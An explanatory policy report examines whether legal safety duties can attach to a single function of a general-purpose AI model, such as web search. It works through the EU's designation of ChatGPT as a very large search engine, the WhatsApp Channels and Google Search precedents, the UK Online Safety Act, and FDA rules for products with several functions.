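# Can safety obligations be attached to one capability of a general-purpose AI model?

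## How one model serves many functions, and what a rule can attach to

A general-purpose AI model is software that can do many kinds of tasks, from translating a letter to writing a computer program, without being designed for any one of them. Products such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude let people use these models through a chat window. Legislators wrote most of their rules for products with one main purpose, such as search engines, social networks or hiring software, and now have to decide how those rules apply to a product that does some of the work of each.

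One option is to regulate only one of a model's functions. The clearest case so far dates from 31 August 2026, when the European Commission classified ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's online safety law, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026). ChatGPT also performs tasks other than search, such as writing poems and fixing code. Whether a duty that covers only search makes sense depends largely on how the product works internally. If the same components produce both search answers and poems, it may be hard to apply a rule to one without affecting the other.

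### One set of weights

The core of a model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units with connections of varying strength between them. The weights are the numbers that record those strengths, and they determine how the model turns an input into an output. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that an algorithm sets the weights during training by adjusting them whenever the network makes a mistake. The first stage, pre-training, runs through billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

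A language model is trained on a narrow exercise in which software hides a word in a passage and the network has to predict it. This is called self-supervision because the text supplies both the question and the correct answer. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, trace the model's versatility to this exercise. Filling a gap in a pharmacology textbook requires some knowledge of pharmacology, and filling one in a court judgment requires some knowledge of law. To predict words well in any text, the network has to build an internal representation that works for all kinds of text, and it uses that same representation for every later request.

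Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a large collection of radiological images. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's existing weights, whereas a new task for an older, single-purpose system usually meant building a new model. Wang and colleagues therefore still count a model as general-purpose after a developer fine-tunes it for one job.

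This procedure does not reserve some weights for chemistry and others for law. Weights might still specialise, and only experiments can show how far they do. Where they do not, changing or removing one capability also changes others, which is called capability entanglement.

The model is only part of the product. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models of different sizes with a chat interface, content processing, web access and connections to other applications. Engineers can alter most of those surrounding parts without changing any model's weights.

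### A question about a local election

A voter might ask a chatbot, "Who is standing in my local election?" McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, cites a Pew Research Center survey in which about 42% of American chatbot users said they use chatbots to search for information.

Before the question reaches the model, the surrounding software adds material to it, including the system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the company. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes system prompts that give the model instructions on political neutrality in every conversation on Claude.ai. The software also gives the model a list of outside tools it can use, which may include web search.

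The model's first output can then be either an answer or a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format that software outside the model recognises and carries out. The weights themselves have no connection to the web. According to OpenAI's guide for software developers, the model chooses between the two by default, based on the prompt. A ChatGPT user can also force a search by selecting it from a menu.

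How often a model searches the web unprompted can be measured. Anthropic wrote more than 200 questions about the 2026 US midterm elections, put each in three wordings, and counted how many triggered a search. Opus 4.7 searched 92% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 searched 95% of the time. Anthropic reads this as evidence that users consistently get up-to-date information. That is reasonable, but the models still did not search in 8% and 5% of cases. Across all subjects, the share of searches is far lower. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) puts it at 46% of ChatGPT queries.

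If the model does issue a tool call, it will probably not pass on the voter's own words. According to OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT typically rewrites a question into one or more targeted queries and sends them to outside search providers. It can draw on the user's approximate location, which it infers from the IP address, and on what it has stored from earlier conversations. In the page's example, "good restaurants near me" from someone in the San Francisco area becomes "top restaurants San Francisco". In the same way, "my local election" would become the name of a town and a council, and if the model guessed the wrong town, the search results and the answer would be wrong too.

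The search provider looks the query up in its index, a stored catalogue of web pages, and returns results. The software gives these to the model along with the original question. The model may then search again, open one of the pages, or look for a phrase within it. OpenAI's system records each of these steps as a separate item in its output, and developers can request a complete list of the web addresses consulted, which is often longer than the list of sources cited in the answer. Some facts come from direct data feeds instead of web search. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes one feed of American registration deadlines and polling places from Democracy Works, an election-information organisation, and another of live vote counts from The Associated Press.

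Once the material is there, the model writes the reply with the same weights it would have used to write the poem. OpenAI earlier gave search its own model, which *Introducing ChatGPT search* describes as a fine-tuned version of the general model GPT-4o. Developers on one of the company's older interfaces still have to use a specialised search model, but for new projects the developer guide attaches the search tool to GPT-6.2 Astra, a general model. A company can therefore give search its own weights, although in the GPT-4o case those weights started out as the general ones.

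In the last step, separate programs called filters detect and block harmful inputs or outputs. Anthropic's automated classifiers detect possible violations of its usage policy, such as spreading false information about voting. This is different from checking that a list of candidates is complete, so such a filter could pass a polite answer that unintentionally leaves out a name.

### The same question without a search

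If the model answers without searching, it relies on patterns learned in training, and the log contains no web addresses. Anthropic warns that its models' training data ends at a cutoff date, so they will not automatically know of a recent candidacy. The problem is worse for local elections than for national ones, because the training data may contain very little about a council ward even from before the cutoff.

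The reply can still look complete. *Electoral Hallucinations*, a study by the British think tank Demos, tested ChatGPT, Google Gemini, Grok, Google AI Overviews and one other service on a single day before the 2026 Scottish election, Local Government Lawyer reports. The errors included a wrong date for election day, an invented candidate and a made-up expenses scandal. Some of these may not be failures of memory. Google AI Overviews summarises search results, and a model can misread a page it has just retrieved.

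For the voter, the two routes differ mainly in whether the answer carries links, but the difference matters much more to someone enforcing a rule, partly because search can be turned off. OpenAI's *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu* explains that an administrator can disable search for a workspace, and that ChatGPT will then not search even if a user asks it to. The voter can still ask the question, though, and the model can still try to answer from its weights, without sources. A rule that made searching burdensome enough could push a company toward these unsourced answers.

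Some cases fall in between. OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* describes a setting under which ChatGPT searches OpenAI's stored copies of web pages, without sending a request to the live web when the user asks. Most people would still call this a search, since it uses an index and sources.

### Two meanings of "capability"

People use the word "capability" for both of the things that the election question brings out, and much confusion comes from running them together.

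Web search is a feature, meaning a function that a product offers its users and that has parts outside the model's weights. Engineers can inspect, replace or disconnect those parts, which include the tool, the index and the log. Knowledge of virology is a capability in the stricter sense, an ability of the model itself. It came from the same pre-training as everything else the model can do. It has no supplier of its own, and engineers cannot switch it off separately. A company can add a filter that stops the model from answering questions about dangerous viruses, but the knowledge stays in the weights.

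The distinction is not entirely clean. A search feature relies on the model's ability to recognise that a question needs fresh information, write a good query and summarise web pages accurately, and these abilities are in the weights. A model that knows little virology can also look some up if it has a search tool. Still, the two cases pose different problems for a regulator. A regulator can identify the search component and check what it did, but would have to judge the model's knowledge of virology from its behaviour and perhaps from whatever researchers can find by examining the weights.

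### Five things a rule can attach to

Every legal duty binds a person or company. The regulatory target is what the duty attaches to, and an AI product has at least five possible targets. The table gives an existing rule for each. Its last column shows how a hypothetical duty to give accurate answers about election candidates would look in the same form.

| Target | An existing rule of this kind | What a duty of accuracy about candidates would cover |
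|---|---|---|
| Weights | The EU AI Act's obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models | The model in every product that runs on it, including other companies' products |
| Feature | ChatGPT's designation as a search engine under the DSA | At least the answers that follow a web search |
| Whole service | Reddit's designation as a very large online platform under the DSA | Every answer ChatGPT gives, from the web or from memory |
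| Use | Colorado's 2024 act on "high-risk" AI systems | Anyone who informs voters by means of AI, with any model |
| Company | US financial rules that vary with the size of the institution | The company's procedures for testing and correcting answers, across all its products |

The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model applies however the provider places the model on the market, so the duty applies to the model whichever product it is used in. Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries* reproduces this definition in a catalogue of legal definitions. The two DSA rows come from the same day. CADE's *EU classifies ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox as very large online services* reports that the Commission treats ChatGPT as a "hybrid service" that generates responses and can also search the web, while Reddit qualifies because its users create and share content. Whether Colorado's act applies depends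 on what an AI system is for, such as making decisions about hiring or loans.

The financial example is from Ball and Ramakrishnan's *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). They want the same type of rules for the most advanced AI developers, and their sample wording would cover any firm that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general AI models.

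Ball and Ramakrishnan also separate a rule's trigger, the fact that brings someone under it, from its substance, what that person then has to do. The two can have different targets. A law might apply to a company because of one model it has trained, and then regulate how the company guards its secrets or vets its staff. Similarly, a rule might be triggered by the number of people who use a search feature, and impose a duty to reduce false answers. If the falsehoods arise because the model summarises correct pages badly, fixing them may mean changing the model's weights, and so the whole model.

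Wang and colleagues object to regulating the weights directly because a general-purpose model has no single purpose for a rule to serve. The same model can write children's stories, where the concern is unsuitable material, draft legal documents, where it is invented case law, and produce code, where it is security holes. The only properties common to all these uses are technical ones, such as the model's size or the computing power it needs, and these are poor guides to any particular harm. A duty on one feature, such as search, avoids this objection because people search to find things out and a regulator can say what a bad result looks like. But the rule then has to separate that feature from the rest of a model that was built without such divisions.

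### When a duty on one capability is coherent

Such a duty is coherent if it meets three conditions:

1. Its scope can be defined, so that a company and a regulator who look at the same answer will agree on whether the duty applies to it.
2. The company can change the regulated part without uncontrolled effects on the rest.
3. Someone can check whether the company has complied.

Web search meets each of them in part. A definition could rest on the tool call, which is a definite event, but a voter who gets an answer from memory had the same need and runs a greater risk of an out-of-date reply. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that answering from memory also serves the purpose of a search engine and that the law should not dismiss it on technical grounds. Some changes are easy. OpenAI's developer settings can restrict a search to as many as 100 named websites, or block as many, without affecting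 the poems the model writes. Getting the model to search on the last 5 or 8% of election questions is harder. The company can add an instruction to the system prompt, which the model may not follow, or train the model further, which alters weights that every other function uses. Checking is easy where a log lists the pages consulted. An answer from memory leaves no such list, so an inspector can only ask the question many times and compare the replies with the official list of candidates.

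Virology is harder on all three counts. Much of what would help someone misuse a virus also helps a student of vaccines, so the scope is hard to define. There is no component to adjust, and trying to remove the knowledge from the weights may also remove some related biology. A test can show that the knowledge is present if the model answers correctly, but if the model fails, the inspector still has to work out whether the knowledge is gone or the questions did not elicit it.

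## Writing a definition that covers one function and not the rest

A duty on web search or medical advice needs wording that separates that function from everything else the product does. Rule-makers in the EU, the UK and the US have tried at least six ways of writing such wording. They designed most of these for other products, such as social networks and newspaper websites, and the wording can have odd results when applied to a chatbot.

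One example will serve for all six. A company offers a chatbot with a web search tool, and a user asks it three questions. The model searches to answer "Which pharmacies near me are open tonight?" It answers "What does ibuprofen do in the body?" from memory, using only its weights. Then the user asks, "I take tablets for blood pressure. How much ibuprofen can I take for my knee?" Ibuprofen can weaken the effect of some blood-pressure drugs, so a careless answer could do harm, and the model might or might not search before answering. Searching and recalling are ways of producing an answer, while medical advice is a purpose that an answer serves. A definition based on how the model answers will therefore cover some medical questions and miss others, and a definition based on medical advice will cover some searches and miss others.

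### What the service lets people do

The DSA defines a search engine by what it lets users do. Article 3(j), as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, defines an online search engine as an intermediary service that "allows users to input queries" in order to search "in principle, all websites", or all those in one language. The query can be on any subject and can be a keyword, voice request, phrase or other input. The results can be in any format, so a written answer may count as well as a list of links.

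The word "allows" refers to what the service offers, regardless of what happens in a particular exchange. Taken alone, it would make the chatbot a search engine even when it explains ibuprofen from memory, because the user could have used it to search. Recital 15 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) limits this. Under the recital, one of the numbered explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, the rules apply only to those of a provider's services that fall within the Act. A company can follow this once someone has divided its product into services, but the recital gives no method for dividing a single chat window.

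The phrase "in principle, all websites" excludes a search box that covers one newspaper's archive. It may also exclude some chatbots. A medical chatbot that consulted only a list of approved health sites would arguably not be a search engine. The restriction might well make its answers safer, but it would also take the product outside the duty.

Under the DSA, a search engine must also be an "intermediary service", meaning one that transmits, caches or hosts information that its users provide. A post on the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2026) argues that ChatGPT meets this condition if its search function is considered separately, because it stores users' feedback to personalise the results, which counts as hosting. This may be right about the feedback, but it is a weaker reason for a duty to cover the text of a recalled answer, which the company's own model composed.

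Recital 119 of the EU's AI Act deals with chatbots more directly. Under it, AI systems can provide online search engines, in particular "to the extent that" a chatbot searches in principle all websites, incorporates the results into its "existing knowledge" and generates "a single output that combines different sources of information". This description is technically loose, because the search results are added to the text the model is working on and don't change its weights, so the model retains none of them once that text is gone. The important words for drafting are "to the extent that". They make coverage depend on the search, so the definition covers the pharmacy answer but not the ibuprofen explanation.

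A single answer can combine searched and unsearched information. Suppose the model looks up the user's blood-pressure drug but gives the ibuprofen dose without searching. Since the recital treats the reply as a single output, the more natural reading is that a duty on search covers the dose too. A court could take a narrower view, because recitals only guide interpretation and this one is in a different law from the definition it explains.

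If the model answers a question about a dose without searching, the definition does not cover the answer. Two users could type the same question and get the same wrong advice, but only one would be protected, because the model searched for that user and not for the other. Neither user would have noticed the difference.

### An exception for minor features

Lawmakers can also define a broad category and exempt minor features. The DSA does this in its definition of an online platform (Article 3(i)), but not in its definition of a search engine. A chatbot company therefore cannot rely on the exemption to argue that search is only a small part of its product.

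An online platform is a hosting service that stores information for its users and disseminates it to the public. As the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces the article, the exception applies where this dissemination is only "a minor and purely ancillary feature" of something else the company offers, or a small part of what its main service does. The company then has to meet two further conditions:

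- For objective and technical reasons, people cannot use the feature without the other service.
- Building the feature into the other service is not a means of getting around the Act.

The European Union's legislators gave two examples. The comments section of an online newspaper could qualify, because it is clearly ancillary to news that the publisher takes editorial responsibility for. Comments on a social network are ancillary to the posts above them, but they do not qualify where they are clearly more than a minor feature. A feature therefore has to be both ancillary and minor to qualify.

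The clause would matter for the example chatbot only if the company added something like a public gallery where users post their conversations. The platform rules might not apply to a little-used gallery that works only inside the chatbot. The clause would not affect the three answers, since the chatbot gives them privately to one person.

The clause would work awkwardly if a legislator copied it into a duty on search. Search would probably fail the test of size, given how often chatbots use it. But it could easily pass the test of inseparability, because the model writes the query, reads the pages and composes the reply, and the search tool is no use to a user without it. The more tightly a company integrates a feature into its model, the stronger its claim to the exemption. This does little harm when the feature is a newspaper's comments section, but in a safety duty it would reward the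 designs that are hardest to inspect. The only safeguard would be the rule against circumvention, and to apply it a regulator may have to show why the engineers built the product as they did.

### Naming the feature

On 26 January 2026 the European Commission designated WhatsApp as a very large online platform because of one feature, Channels, which lets people send updates to a broad audience and had reached the threshold of 45 million users in the EU. The Commission describes WhatsApp as a "hybrid service", with features of both private messaging and an online platform (*Commission designates WhatsApp as Very Large Online Platform*, 2026). Private messages and calls stay outside the definition of a platform.

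This is the closest precedent for a duty on one function of a chatbot, and it worked partly because the legislators had drawn the line in advance. Recital 14 of the DSA excludes emails and private messages because the sender chooses a finite number of recipients. It adds that the platform rules may apply to "public groups or open channels". To prevent a public channel from being disguised as a private group, it also treats a group's contents as public if the group requires registration but admits everyone without a human deciding whom to let in.

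The test therefore depends on who chooses the audience, which an outsider can check by looking at how the feature works. Users also know which side of the line they are on, since posting to a Channel and messaging a friend are different actions. People can forward a Channel post to a private chat, but it is still clear which side of the line the original and the copy each fall on.

The division is less clear in the obligations of Meta, WhatsApp's owner. The Commission designated WhatsApp by name and gave Meta four months to bring it into compliance with the extra obligations, which include assessing and mitigating systemic risks such as electoral manipulation and the spread of illegal content. If a false story starts in a Channel and then spreads through private groups, an assessment limited to Channels would miss much of its effect. The announcement doesn't specify how far Meta must trace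 such a story beyond Channels.

A regulator could name "web search" in the example chatbot in the same way. That would be simple if users always selected search from a menu, since a menu choice is as visible as posting to a Channel, but in practice the model usually triggers the search. The definition would cover the pharmacy answer but not the ibuprofen explanation, and it would cover the dose question only if the model ran a search for it. Naming "medical advice" would be harder still, because a general chatbot may have no button or separate screen for it.

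### Naming the products

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority instead listed which Google products its rules could cover. On 10 October 2025 the CMA (2025) gave Google "strategic market status" in general search and search advertising, which allows the CMA to impose conduct rules on a company with entrenched market power. The designation includes AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows above its search results, and AI Mode, its conversational form of search, but leaves out the Gemini assistant, Google's general chatbot. It also includes the "Top Stories" box and the news tab on the results page, but not the separate Google News app.

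The list rested on a functional definition in the CMA's proposed decision of June 2025, which described general search as a service that searches the web, and can draw on other sources, to return information on any subject. *UK Competition and Markets Authority Strategic Market Status Investigation* (Cooper, Arnao and Showalter, 2025), a response from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy research centre, observed that on its face this definition would also cover Gemini, the image-search tool Google Lens and several other products. The CMA excluded Gemini after weighing how Google supplies it and how people use it, with factors including its separate branding and its use of Google Search for only a minority of prompts. For those prompts, the CMA reasoned, Gemini was acting as a user of Google's search service. The CMA included AI Overviews and AI Mode as generative features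 of Google Search itself.

Cooper and colleagues supported the inclusion of those two features, arguing that Google would otherwise have a reason to steer people towards the parts of the results page that no rule covered. They were less happy with the reasoning on Gemini, because it relied on several facts that Google could easily change. Google had already folded its earlier products Bard and Duet AI into the Gemini brand, and it could make Gemini search more often as soon as the decision was final. The CMA had not indicated what share of searches would make it reconsider, and Google had no duty to report that share.

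They also doubted that Gemini was an ordinary user of Google Search. In an American court case, a Google DeepMind vice president testified that the Gemini app can send queries to Search and get back a list of web documents. An OpenAI witness testified that Google had been unwilling to give OpenAI similar access. This matters for any rule that treats the model and the search engine as separate parties, because a company that owns both can decide how separate they are.

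In its final decision, the CMA kept Gemini out of scope. It said it would keep the matter under review because it was uncertain how the market was developing, and that it could amend the scope after consultation. This partly answers the complaint about durability, but leaves Google and its competitors unsure how long the boundary will last.

The designation itself imposed no requirements. According to the CMA's case page, *Google's general search and search advertising services*, the authority began consulting on conduct rules on 28 January 2026. Cooper and colleagues point out that the rules can apply to products outside the product list. For example, a requirement to offer people a choice of search engine might have to apply in Gemini and in Google's browser. This is another case where what triggers a rule differs from what the rule requires.

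A safety law that listed products in this way would make it clear whether the example chatbot was covered. If the chatbot were on the list, as AI Mode is, all three of its answers would probably be in scope, including the ones from memory, because the CMA's proposed scope covered everything Google Search returns, including generative features. If the chatbot were off the list, as Gemini is, even the pharmacy answer would be out of scope, although the opening hours might have come from a listed search engine.

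### Listing the kinds of service

The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 applies to services that perform certain functions. Ofcom, which enforces the Act, lists three in its explainer *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025): letting users share content with each other, searching more than one website or database, and publishing pornography. The Act covers a chatbot that does any of these or forms part of a service that does. A chatbot that only talks to one person at a time is not covered unless it searches multiple websites or databases or can generate pornographic content.

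The UK's test of "more than one website" is much easier to meet than the EU's "all websites". The medical chatbot with a list of approved health sites would be a search service under UK law, though it might not be a search engine under EU law.

The gap became a political issue in early 2026, when people used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised images of real people without their consent. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) explains that Ofcom could open an investigation into the social network X because Grok was built into it. In February, Ofcom decided against investigating xAI over the standalone Grok service. Different duties could therefore apply to the same image depending on whether someone made it with Grok on X or with the standalone service.

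Adding a search function would not necessarily close the gap. *Grokking the Online Safety Act* (Rei-Anderson, 2026) shows that a chatbot can be a regulated search service while much of what it writes remains unregulated. The illegal-content duties for search services concern content that people may encounter in search results, and the Act defines those as results of a search request "made by the user". When a model decides to search and writes the query itself, it is unclear whether even the pages it finds would qualify. Text that the model composes fits the definition less well still. For services where users share content, the duties cover only what another user might encounter, so they would probably not cover a private conversation with a chatbot.

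On this reading, the example chatbot is a regulated service, but the duties cover at most what it found about pharmacies. Ofcom had taken a broader view in 2024, at least of chatbots that users create and share. It wrote that anything such a bot produces is user-generated content under the Act. Rei-Anderson considers that claim questionable.

On 15 February, the UK government (2026) announced an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let it require chatbots not covered by the Online Safety Act to protect their users from illegal content. The amendment became law at the end of April as section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. It lets ministers amend the Online Safety Act by regulations to reduce the risks from illegal AI-generated content and from the use of AI services to commit or facilitate serious listed offences. It does not yet impose any duty on chatbot companies.

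The new definition hardly depends on function. An "AI service" is any internet service that can generate AI content, or has a part that can, "no matter what proportion of content on the service is AI-generated". This is close to the opposite of the EU's exception for minor features. The rule is limited to illegal output, whether or not the model searched. Ministers can still regulate by function, because the power lets them make rules for particular kinds of AI service, or only for content from specified tools or functionalities. They can also exempt some providers.

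The government has not yet used the power. On 8 December 2026 it opened a consultation that runs until 26 January 2027, with regulations to follow later in 2027. *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots*, from the culture department, DCMS (2026), acknowledges that two chatbots posing a similar risk can have different protections under the present law. The consultation also covers image, video and audio generators and tools that act on a user's behalf. Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026) adds that the plan would create a new category of AI services under Ofcom, and that the government has already decided to close the gaps and is asking how to do it.

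Before the amendment passed, Rei-Anderson warned that simply adding chatbots to the list might achieve little, since Parliament built the Act's duties around the spread of content and a chatbot can do harm without spreading anything. The new power meets much of that objection because ministers can change definitions and write new duties that merely resemble the old ones. But the law firm Stephenson Harwood notes in *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* (2026) that the measures are confined to illegal conduct. Bad advice about an ibuprofen dose is dangerous but usually lawful, so the new power would not normally cover it.

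### Reviewing one function and whatever affects it

Medical software often includes non-medical functions, so the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has dealt with mixed products for years. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, the FDA may not regulate a non-medical software function as a medical device merely because it shares a product with a medical function. When assessing the medical function, however, the agency may examine how the other functions affect it.

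The FDA's guidance *Multiple Function Device Products* (2020) sets out a procedure for this. A function is a distinct purpose of the product, so software meant to store, transfer and analyse data has three. The company identifies the function that needs review, then checks whether any of the others could affect its safety or effectiveness. If one could make it riskier or less effective, the company has to assess and reduce that risk. The FDA also encourages companies to keep functions separate in their design, since functions that share code, data or computing resources can interfere with each other in more ways.

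The FDA's method allows for capability entanglement more than the other five techniques do. The others divide functions into those the rule covers and those it doesn't, then largely ignore the second group. The FDA's method includes asking which other functions could affect the one under review. In the example chatbot, the function under review would be advice on doses. The search tool affects that advice, because a bad page can produce a bad dose. So does the model's general knowledge of drugs, which it also uses to explain ibuprofen. Since all three answers come from the same weights, every other function might affect the advice on doses. A company that retrained the model to write better poetry would have to check whether that advice had changed. In practice, a review that formally covers one function would therefore involve much of the model.

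Medical device law is weakest in how it decides which software it covers. Software is a medical device if its maker intends it for purposes such as diagnosing or treating disease, and the maker's own claims are important evidence of intent. A company that advertises its chatbot as a dosing adviser invites review, but one that sells a general assistant with a notice that it does not give medical advice has a good argument that its product is not a medical device, even if thousands of people ask it about their medicines every day.

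### How companies could respond

Each technique gives a company a reason to change its product in ways that may have nothing to do with safety. The table shows how each of the six techniques would apply to the example chatbot if a safety duty were based on it.

| Technique | Catches | Misses | Redesign it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| What users can do (DSA search definition, with Recital 119) | The pharmacy answer, and the dose answer if the model searched | Answers from memory | Search less often, or only on a fixed list of sites |
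| Exception for minor features (DSA platform definition) | A popular public gallery of conversations | A small gallery, and all private answers | Make the feature inseparable from the main service |
| Named feature (WhatsApp Channels) | Whatever runs through the named feature | The same function elsewhere in the product | Move the function to a part with another name |
| Named products (Google Search) | Every answer from a listed product | Every answer from an unlisted one | Rebrand, or shift users to the unlisted product |
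| Kinds of service (Online Safety Act before new regulations) | A chatbot that searches several sites, though perhaps not the text it writes | A standalone chatbot without search, sharing or pornography | Remove search or sharing |
| One function and its influences (FDA) | Advice on doses, if the company offers the chatbot for that purpose, and whatever affects the advice | The same advice from a general assistant | Disclaim medical use |

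Some of these redesigns would leave users worse off, as when a chatbot searches less in order to avoid a duty on search. A disclaimer costs almost nothing and may change very little about what people ask. By contrast, if ministers in the UK write a duty about illegal output, the company's easiest way out is to produce less of it, which is what the duty is for. (It might also block some lawful material to be safe.)

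Anyone drafting such a rule can therefore test it by identifying the fact that decides whether the rule applies and asking what happens if the company changes that fact. For the dose question, the fact could be that the chatbot recommended an amount of a medicine to a particular person, whether or not it searched and whatever the company calls the product. A company could escape that definition only by no longer giving the advice. The drawback is that someone has to recognise such advice in ordinary conversation, where it may come up halfway through a chat about a sore knee. Unlike a search, which is logged as a tool call, the advice has no log entry to identify it.

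## The EU's designation of ChatGPT as a search engine

The European Commission had to answer many of these drafting questions when it applied the DSA's definition of a search engine to ChatGPT. Its decision settles that the definition covers the product, but lawyers disagree about which of the product's functions the resulting duties cover.

### From a user count to a decision

The case started in October 2025, when OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had an average of 120.4 million monthly users in the EU. The DSA requires platforms and search engines to publish this figure every six months, and the Commission can designate a service as "very large" once it reaches 45 million. A Commission spokesperson said that officials were assessing OpenAI's figure and whether they needed clarifications, according to Jahangir (2025), in *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA*.

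The assessment took ten months and was still under way in April 2026, when a spokesman gave much the same answer in Reuters' *EU weighing tighter regulation for OpenAI under Digital Services Act* (2026). ChatGPT had so many users that the difficulty was probably in deciding how to classify it. A Commission source quoted in Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform* said that ChatGPT is like a search engine because it can send people to a website on request. The source added that the conclusion would have been different for a chatbot built into a social network, as Grok is.

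The Commission announced its decision on 31 August 2026 and gave its reasons in two sentences. It said that ChatGPT responds to prompts and queries, "including by searching the web", and is therefore "a hybrid service that qualifies as an online search engine" (European Commission, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*). It did not explain in the announcement how the designation applies when ChatGPT answers without searching. The full text of the decision would be a better guide, but the Commission had not published it in early September, when most of the commentary appeared.

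By December 2026, there was no public sign that OpenAI had challenged the designation in court or that the Commission had issued guidance on the designation's scope. EU law gives a company a little over two months to challenge such a decision, so the deadline has probably passed, although a challenge filed shortly before it can take some weeks to become public.

### What OpenAI has to do

ChatGPT already had to follow the DSA's general rules for search engines. Designation adds a second set of duties:

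- OpenAI must assess the systemic risks of its service every year, and again before it launches a function likely to have a critical impact on them.
- It must take measures to reduce those risks.
- It must submit to an independent audit every year.
- It must give vetted researchers data for studying the risks and the measures against them.
- It must publish a register of the advertisements it shows, including who was targeted and how many people each one reached.

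The risks include illegal content and harm to minors, users' physical and mental well-being, fundamental rights, elections and public security. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue for breaches.

Press reports give different dates for when these duties begin. MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU's DSA* (2026) and The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* gave the end of November. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) gave the end of December. Two law firm articles, Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU* and Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*, gave January 2027. The Commission's text allows four months from notification, "i.e. by January 2027". Four months from 31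 August run to the end of December, so the December and January dates are effectively the same. The November date may come from an early version of the press release. There seems to have been more than one version, because the release PPC Land describes says the Irish regulator will help supervise Reddit, while the current text names the Dutch regulator.

Enforcement is likely to be slow. The Commission designated the shopping site Temu on 31 May 2024 and fined it €200 million on 28 May 2026 for failing to assess the risks of illegal products. At that pace, a first decision against ChatGPT would come in the summer of 2028. Until then, OpenAI will initially decide which of ChatGPT's functions belong in the risk assessment.

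Some of the duties are hard to confine to search. In August 2026, ChatGPT began showing advertisements to users of its Free and Go plans in Europe, chosen partly by the topic of the conversation. The advertisement register covers advertisements on a provider's online interface, and ChatGPT shows answers with and without search in the same chat window. Leaving out the advertisements next to answers without search would take extra work and make the register less useful.

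Data access raises a similar problem. Natali Helberger, a professor of information law at the University of Amsterdam, told Jahangir that researchers' access rights might extend to training data or model weights if they needed these to identify a systemic risk. If a general-purpose model writes the search answers, researchers who got its weights to study search would also have the weights used for its other functions.

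### Which functions the duties cover

Politico reads the designation most narrowly, as leaving ChatGPT's conversations largely uncovered, according to The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine*. The DSA should now apply when someone asks ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election, but may not when the same person talks to it about whom to vote for.

The example is a little misleading because it divides questions by subject, while the DSA's definition depends on whether the service searches. ChatGPT can name candidates from memory, and it can look up three party manifestos during a conversation about whom to vote for. If the duties are confined to search, they cover that conversation but not the list of candidates given from memory.

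The word "hybrid" gives some support to the narrow reading, since the Commission had also used it for WhatsApp when it left out private messages. But the DSA's recitals explicitly exclude private messages, and the ChatGPT announcement has no such exclusion. The list of risks also includes mental well-being, which has more to do with long conversations than with looking things up. This is only weak evidence for a broader reading, because the Commission gave the same list for Reddit and Roblox.

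Christel Schaldemose, a Danish member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the DSA, objects to the consequences of the narrow reading. She said that ChatGPT is "much more than a search engine" and that risks such as emotional dependency and manipulative design fall outside the strongest obligations. The DSA's ban on manipulative design and its specific article on protecting minors apply to online platforms, so neither covers a service that is only a search engine. OpenAI would have to address these problems, if at all, as systemic risks.

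Before the Commission decided, Joan Barata, a visiting law professor at Católica University in Porto, objected to classifying ChatGPT as a search engine. He told Jahangir that only some features of ChatGPT are strictly search, and that the law should distinguish tools that assist a search from those that deliver "elaborated answers, even if originally based on search". The first point is right, and the Commission seems to accept it by calling the service a hybrid. The second is hard to reconcile with the law's text, which allows a search engine's results to be in any format. An elaborate answer based on a search is therefore still a search result.

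Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), of the technology-law consultancy AWO, read the decision more broadly in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. They write that it does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions, and they compare it to the designation of Snapchat, which rested on its social-networking component and not on its messaging service. The comparison is odd because the Commission seems to have separated Snapchat's functions. It makes more sense if they mean that the Commission names the whole product even when only one component qualifies, as it also did with WhatsApp. But then we can infer little about the decision's scope from the product it names.

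Vermeulen and Lemoine's better argument is based on Article 34(1), which requires a company to assess risks from the design or functioning of its service "and its related systems". They think there is a case that the chat function is a related system of the search engine. The Commission used similar wording in its announcement, saying it gains powers to investigate the functionalities behind the services and, "where applicable, any related system". It used the same words for all three services it designated that day, so it did not write them with chat in mind.

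The argument could mean that the model is a related system. This seems clearly right, because Article 34 expressly includes algorithmic systems and the search feature cannot work without the model. The Commission said something similar in 2025, when it told Jahangir that a large language model could come within the DSA if it was part of a designated service. The argument could also mean that the whole chat function is a related system, including conversations that involve no search, which is a much broader claim.

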